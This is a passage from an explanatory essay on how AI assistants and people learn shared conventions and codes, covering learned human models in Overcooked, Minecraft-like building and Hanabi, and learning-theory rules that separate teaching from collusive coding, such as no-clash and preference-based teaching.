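A designer can instead learn the human's policy from data and hold it fixed while training the robot. This excludes arbitrary codes because the simulated person can't change her behavior to follow one. If the recordings show that people pass the trees on either side regardless of what they want, the robot gains nothing by treating the walks as signals. Fixing the policy also simplifies the computation. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is a single-agent planning problem.

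Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a game based on Overcooked, where two cooks have to coordinate in a small kitchen. Agents trained with a human model did better with simulated people than agents trained through self-play did. The same pattern appeared with real people, "though less strongly", and the gains there came from agents adapting to how the person played.

*AssistanceZero* applies the approach to a much larger problem. An assistant helps a player build a house on a grid of 1,100 positions without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player is building. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, with an experienced player assisting in half of those sessions. They trained a neural network to imitate these people, then combined it with planning because the network built too slowly by imitation alone. Finally, they trained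 the assistant. During training, it predicted the design and the person's next actions, and used both predictions to search ahead.

An assistant could exploit the quirks of a learned human model, just as a greedy robot exploits sampling noise. To check for this, Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with the human models it hadn't trained with, and in most cases the assistant still reduced the work those models had to do.

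In a study, real people also built the same house with each of three assistants and rated each assistant from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it would remove the other extra blocks. Nobody had programmed it to interpret a broken block this way, but a person would expect it to.

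The study found that a model based on five people can produce an assistant that others find useful. It didn't include an assistant trained by self-play, so it didn't measure how much harm an arbitrary code would have done. AH2AC2, a 2025 challenge for the card game Hanabi, uses the same kind of model for testing, with simulated human players built from games on a public website.

### What people expect a hint to mean

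An assistant with no code of its own can still fail if it doesn't know the codes that people already use. Fukushima and colleagues measured how much people rely on such codes in Hanabi. For each card played, they calculated the probability that playing it would be a mistake, given the visible cards and the literal content of every hint so far. The *convention gap* is the difference between these probabilities and how often the plays really were mistakes.

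They applied this to 425 recorded games between people, and to about 2,000 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues that paired people with one of three rule-based agents. The Outer agent gives informative hints without considering what the person will do next. The Intentional agent chooses each hint to prompt a specific action from the person. The Full agent does this too, and also infers which action the person's own hints are meant to prompt.

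| Person's partner | Mistakes predicted from literal content | Actual mistakes | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three agents, but their risks worked out much less often with Outer. The same difference appeared between games that the same person played with different agents. On average, people scored 12.1 out of 25 with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer, counting a game as zero if it ended with a third mistake.

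The results were worst when people played a card that no hint had pointed to. With a human partner, these plays failed 22% of the time, although the literal content of the hints predicted 69%. With an artificial partner, they failed 84% of the time, more than the 72% predicted. People were probably finding signals in hints that the artificial partner had not intended as signals.

These comparisons have limits. The games between people came from a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so those players probably rely on conventions more than most players do. Two people also supplied 53% of the human plays with artificial partners, although the differences between the agents remained without their plays.

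Agents can misread each other in the same way when one reasons more deeply than the other. Among the off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, so deeper agents inferred much more than the hints' literal content. When one level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, the few cards it played without any hint pointing to them failed 19.5 points more often than the literal content predicted. Starting training from literal behaviour doesn't prevent this, since both agents started there and differed only in depth.

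### Codes that people can learn

People do learn arbitrary codes when they have a reason to. Hanabi players who follow a published system learned it by studying. Robert Hawkins and colleagues have studied how pairs of people develop their own codes by repeatedly describing the same unfamiliar shapes to each other. A long description in the first round shrinks to a word or two in later rounds, and an outsider may not be able to tell which shape the shortened version refers to. A rule against every arbitrary code would also exclude these useful shortcuts.

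How practical a code is to learn depends partly on its size. Suppose the person walking past the trees sticks to one of the 24 codes, and the robot finds out after each attempt which item she wanted. When it sees a new walk, it guesses among the items it hasn't yet matched to another walk. On average, it makes 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.9, mistakes before it knows the whole code. With ten trees and 1,024 items, the same method makes about 1,016 mistakes. A large code needs structure, like that of pointing, that lets a learner work out new signals from old ones.

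Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a human and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds, even if neither knows the other's code at first. In each round, the human has a new goal and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The human follows a plan for both of them and changes it only rarely, so that the assistant has something stable to learn. The assistant uses a learning algorithm that can keep up with those changes.

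The benchmark for the pair's total reward is about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. After T rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly like 1/T^(1/4). If the human and the assistant start with a shared map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies, it shrinks like 1/√T. Reducing the shortfall tenfold then takes about a hundred times as many rounds, rather than ten thousand times as many. So an arbitrary code agreed in advance can make learning much faster. However, the human in this theory runs a demanding algorithm, and a real person would need a simpler way to learn.

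A robot could teach its code to the person using it. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a notepad or a marker. The robot doesn't know which one she wants, and she doesn't know the most efficient way to tell it because she hasn't learned its convention. The arm's movement combines her command with the robot's assistance, so she can learn from the assistance how the robot interprets her commands, though what she learns may apply only to that robot.

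## Rules that separate teaching from coding

Computational learning theory studies how much data a learner needs. In the 1990s, researchers in this field looked for a rule that would separate teachers who give helpful examples from teachers who only send an arbitrary code for the learner to decode.

In this field, a *concept* is a set of objects, and an example is an object labelled as inside or outside the set. Suppose a robot cooks for a person who is allergic to at most one of ten foods. The robot has to consider eleven concepts: the empty set and the ten sets that contain a single food. "Nuts make me ill" is a positive example, and "fish is fine" is a negative one. Here the data are sets of examples, and the hypotheses are concepts.

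A literal learner rules out only the concepts that contradict the examples. If the person is allergic to nuts, one positive example is enough. If she has no allergy, she has to list all ten foods, because after nine she could still be allergic to the tenth. The teaching dimension, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns analysed in 1995, is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept, so it is 10 here and n with n foods.

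A learner that thinks about the teacher needs only one example. When it hears that fish is fine, it can reason that a person with an allergy would have mentioned the allergy instead. The pragmatic robot drew the same kind of conclusion about the grass. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) use a class like the allergy one in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* to argue that the teaching dimension misses part of what cooperation means.

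But a learner that interprets the teacher's choices could also share an arbitrary code with her. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes an extreme case in which the teacher and learner number all the objects and all the concepts, then use the first object to teach the first concept, the second to teach the second, and so on.

### Adding true examples

Goldman and David Mathias proposed a rule against such codes in 1996. The teacher's examples must be true, and a learner that identifies the concept from them must still identify it if someone adds more true examples.

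The inference about allergies passes. If the person has no allergy and says that fish is fine, hearing that milk is fine too doesn't change the robot's conclusion. If she is allergic to nuts, she says so, and no list of safe foods can contradict her.

Suppose they use a code in which "bread is fine" means that she is allergic to eggs, and "milk is fine" means that she is allergic to fish. If she is allergic to eggs, someone could truthfully add that milk is fine. But the robot could have heard the same two sentences if she were allergic to fish. The robot can't be right in both cases, so the code breaks the rule.

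The rule also rejects all 24 codes for the walk past the two trees, since every walk fits every item. But the rule is too strict when data are noisy. If people walk on forbidden grass one time in ten, both routes fit both hypotheses, and the rule rejects the sensible code as well as the reversed one.

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) extends the rule to lessons in which the learner updates its guess after each example. In this setting, the learner must keep its current guess as long as new examples fit it. According to the paper, researchers don't yet understand collusion well in such lessons.

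### Dropping examples that no other concept needs

Zilles and colleagues start from the smallest teaching sets for a literal learner. They then shrink a concept's teaching set to a part of it if that part doesn't appear in any other concept's teaching set. They repeat this with the smaller sets until nothing changes. The *subset teaching dimension* is the number of examples that the hardest concept still needs. In the allergy example, it is 1, because "fish is fine" belongs only to the teaching set for having no allergy.

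Zilles and colleagues give a second example, in which the learner has to find a rule that fixes some bits of a four-bit string and ignores the others. The teacher shows that 0100 and 0111 both satisfy the rule. They presume that most people would conclude that the string has to start with 01, since the teacher wouldn't have kept those two bits the same for no reason. Subset teaching allows this inference, and every such rule then takes at most two examples, however many bits there are. The teaching dimension for four bits is 16, because a literal learner has to see every string before it concludes that none of them satisfies the rule.

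However, subset teaching can break the Goldman–Mathias rule. Suppose the concept contains every number from 1 to 3 that is at or above some threshold:

| Numbers in the concept | Smallest teaching set for a literal learner | What subset teaching needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 is in | 1 is in |
| 2 and 3 | 1 is out, 2 is in | Either of these |
| 3 | 2 is out, 3 is in | Either of these |
| None | 3 is out | 3 is out |

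A teacher could use "1 is out" to indicate the second concept and "3 is in" to indicate the third, even though both statements are true of both concepts. If someone then adds "3 is in" to the teacher's "1 is out", the learner can't tell which statement the teacher chose.

Subset teaching is also *nonmonotonic*, meaning that removing possibilities can make a concept harder to teach. Suppose a person is allergic to one or two of five foods. To identify a single allergy, a literal learner needs to be told that the other four foods are safe. Any three of those statements also appear in the teaching set for another single allergy, so the teacher can't drop any of them. If the person might instead have no allergies, the teaching set must also include the allergy itself. "Nuts make me ill" and "fish is fine" then appear together only in the teaching set for a single nut allergy, so those two statements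 are enough. Removing the no-allergy possibility therefore raises the number of examples needed for the hardest concept from two to four.

Zilles and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable when agents cooperate. The meaning of an example depends on which examples the teacher would have shown for the other concepts, and adding a concept can change those choices.

### Ordering the concepts

*Recursive teaching* is monotonic and meets the Goldman–Mathias rule. The same researchers had introduced it alongside subset teaching in *Teaching Dimensions Based on Cooperative Learning* (2008). The teacher first finds the concepts that are easiest to teach to a literal learner. She sets them aside, finds teaching sets for the easiest of the rest, and continues until she has covered every concept. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the largest number of examples she needs at any stage. With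 the ten foods, the single allergies come first and take one example each. Only the empty set is then left, so the teacher can convey that she has no allergy by giving no examples.

*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) generalises this by letting the teacher and learner agree on an order of preference among the concepts. The learner chooses the concept it most prefers among those that fit the examples. This meets the rule because additional true examples can rule out other concepts but never the one being taught.

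Recursive and preference-based teaching need the same number of examples for the hardest concept when there are finitely many concepts, but they can differ enormously when there are infinitely many. Suppose the concepts are the intervals from 0 to a, for every a from 0 up to but not including 1. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, the teacher only needs to show that a is inside. Recursive teaching can't start, because no finite set of examples singles out one interval for a literal learner.

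Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how few examples any scheme could use without breaking the rule. Two concepts *clash* if the teaching set of each also fits the other. *No-clash teaching* lets the teacher use any teaching sets that avoid clashes. The rule forbids clashes because the combined teaching sets of two clashing concepts would fit both, and the learner would have to name both. If no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits every example and whose whole teaching set is among them, and it will never find two. So no scheme that meets the rule can need fewer examples than no-clash teaching.

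### What these schemes do to the shared matrix

Yang and colleagues linked the teaching dimension to their index, and a similar link for the newer schemes follows from the definitions. Let the rows of M be the teaching sets for n concepts and the columns be the concepts, with a 1 wherever a concept fits a set. As before, draw an arrow from i to j if di, the teaching set for hi, also fits hj.

In preference-based teaching, an arrow from i to j means that the learner prefers hi to hj, so the arrows can't form a loop. Listing the concepts from most to least preferred makes M triangular, and by the representation theorem the Cooperative Index is then 1. Conversely, if M is triangular, the order of its columns is a preference order that works with those teaching sets. Therefore, when there are as many data sets as hypotheses, and each entry of M is 1 or 0 depending on whether the data set fits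 the hypothesis, the index is 1 exactly when preference-based teaching can succeed with those data sets.

The allergy example gives such a table if the data are the ten positive examples and "fish is fine". A literal robot that hears "fish is fine" assigns only a 10% probability to her having no allergy, because nine single allergies are also consistent with it. If both agents sample in proportion, that probability rises to 55% after one more round of reasoning and 70% after two, and approaches 100% with further rounds.

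The result depends on having as many data sets as hypotheses. In the earlier example with "circle", "square" and "thing", a preference order exists, but the speaker also has to use the spare word, so the index is 5/6.

No-clash teaching forbids only loops of two arrows. In the earlier table with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), suppose d1 teaches h1, d2 teaches h2 and d3 teaches h3. The first datum also fits h2, the second also fits h3, and the third also fits h1. This is a loop of three arrows, so no two concepts clash. A second code, which uses d1 for h2, d2 for h3 and d3 for h1, has no clash either. The two codes have equal products, so the index is 0.5. If the teacher uses one code and the learner uses the other, each follows the rule, but the learner always infers the wrong concept.

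Larger loops can lower the index further. If an odd number n of hypotheses are arranged in a circle, and each datum fits its own hypothesis and the next (n − 1)/2, then no two hypotheses clash. Every row and column contains (n + 1)/2 ones, so the agents reach the limit immediately and the index is 2/(n + 1). With 99 hypotheses, the index is 0.02, although a learner who knew the code would always be right.

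### A claimed proof in 2026

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also asked how no-clash teaching relates to learning from random examples. The *VC dimension* of a list of concepts is the largest number of objects that the concepts can label in every possible way, and it determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no case where no-clash teaching needs more examples than the VC dimension, but they couldn't rule one out.

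Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to have proved that the no-clash teaching dimension of a finite class is at most its VC dimension, d. They look for d labelled objects that fit only one concept, use those as its teaching set, remove the concept and repeat. They assume that they can always find such a set.

A known class of ten concepts on five points in a ring contradicts this. Five of the concepts are the pairs of neighbouring points, and the other five add to each pair the point opposite it. We can check by hand that the concepts label some pair of points in all four ways but never label three points in all eight, so the VC dimension is 2. But any labels for two points that fit one concept also fit another, so the procedure can't remove even the first concept.

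The ring is a counterexample to this step of the proof but not to the conclusion. A teacher can convey a pair by showing both its points, and a set of three by showing the point opposite its neighbouring pair and the first point of that pair, going clockwise. No two concepts clash, so two examples are enough, whereas preference-based teaching needs at least three. Cooperative agents who could use only these ten teaching sets would score 0.75, because the sets of three form a loop. Doliwa, Simon and Zilles proved that for many kinds of class, recursive teaching needs no more examples than the VC dimension, but it needs more for this class.

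*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) still describes the question as open but settles it for one family of concepts. Each concept in this family is a point in a network together with its neighbours, and the network can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are always enough to teach such a concept, whereas the best earlier bound was five. If the teacher may use only positive examples, she needs at most four.

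They also prove that deciding whether one example would be enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. The codes that meet the rule with the fewest examples can therefore be hard to find, and two agents who each find one might not find the same one. By contrast, Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a computer can check whether one example is enough for recursive teaching in time proportional to the size of the input.

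### Would people choose these codes?

A code can meet the Goldman–Mathias rule without being natural. The cooking robot could assume that a guest is allergic to nuts unless she says otherwise. Saying nothing would then mean that she has the allergy, and "nuts are fine" would mean that she doesn't. This is a valid preference order, but a guest with no allergies who didn't know about this assumption would say nothing and never be served nuts.

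Searcy and Shafto (2014), in *Learning biases for teaching boolean concepts*, show how many preference orders a teacher and learner could use. Suppose objects are red or not and square or not, which gives four kinds of object and 16 possible concepts. Without any preference among concepts, a teacher has to label all four kinds. The best preference orders reduce this to two on average, but any of the 16 concepts can come first in the order and serve as the default. If the teacher's default is that nothing belongs to the concept, she shows only the kinds that do belong. A learner whose default is that everything belongs will then always conclude that everything does, and will be right for one concept in 16. Searcy and Shafto call communicating beforehand to choose the order "effectively equivalent to telepathy".

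They propose that teachers should leave out irrelevant features instead. If someone says that a red square is a "fep" and doesn't mention its size, the learner can infer that size doesn't matter. The teacher and learner don't need a shared order, but they still need to describe objects using the same features. Zilles and colleagues raise the similar difficulty that a human teacher may not represent a concept the way a machine does.

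Zilles and colleagues also propose a different test for collusion. Renaming the objects or concepts, or swapping "in" and "out" for some object, should change the lesson only by that renaming or swap. Other-play uses a similar idea. In the table with a loop of three, we can swap h2 with h3 and d1 with d3 without changing the table or moving h1, so a scheme that passes the test must treat d1 and d3 as equally good for teaching h1. By the same argument, every datum would have to stand for two hypotheses, so the test rejects a code that the Goldman–Mathias rule allows. Subset teaching passes this test but can break the Goldman–Mathias rule.

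A code that ignores names isn't necessarily natural either, since a teacher could ignore names and still point at the item they don't want. Gao and colleagues note that "coding trick" has no generally accepted definition, partly because a learner who identifies a concept exactly is always decoding the examples to some extent.

People seem to use some of these orders. In the rectangle game of Shafto and colleagues, a learner who prefers smaller rectangles would guess a rectangle with the teacher's points at its corners, as the students did. Another point from inside that rectangle wouldn't change the learner's guess. But a preference for larger rectangles would also satisfy the rule, with the teacher giving points just outside the edges as examples, so something the rule doesn't describe must explain why the students chose the smallest rectangle.
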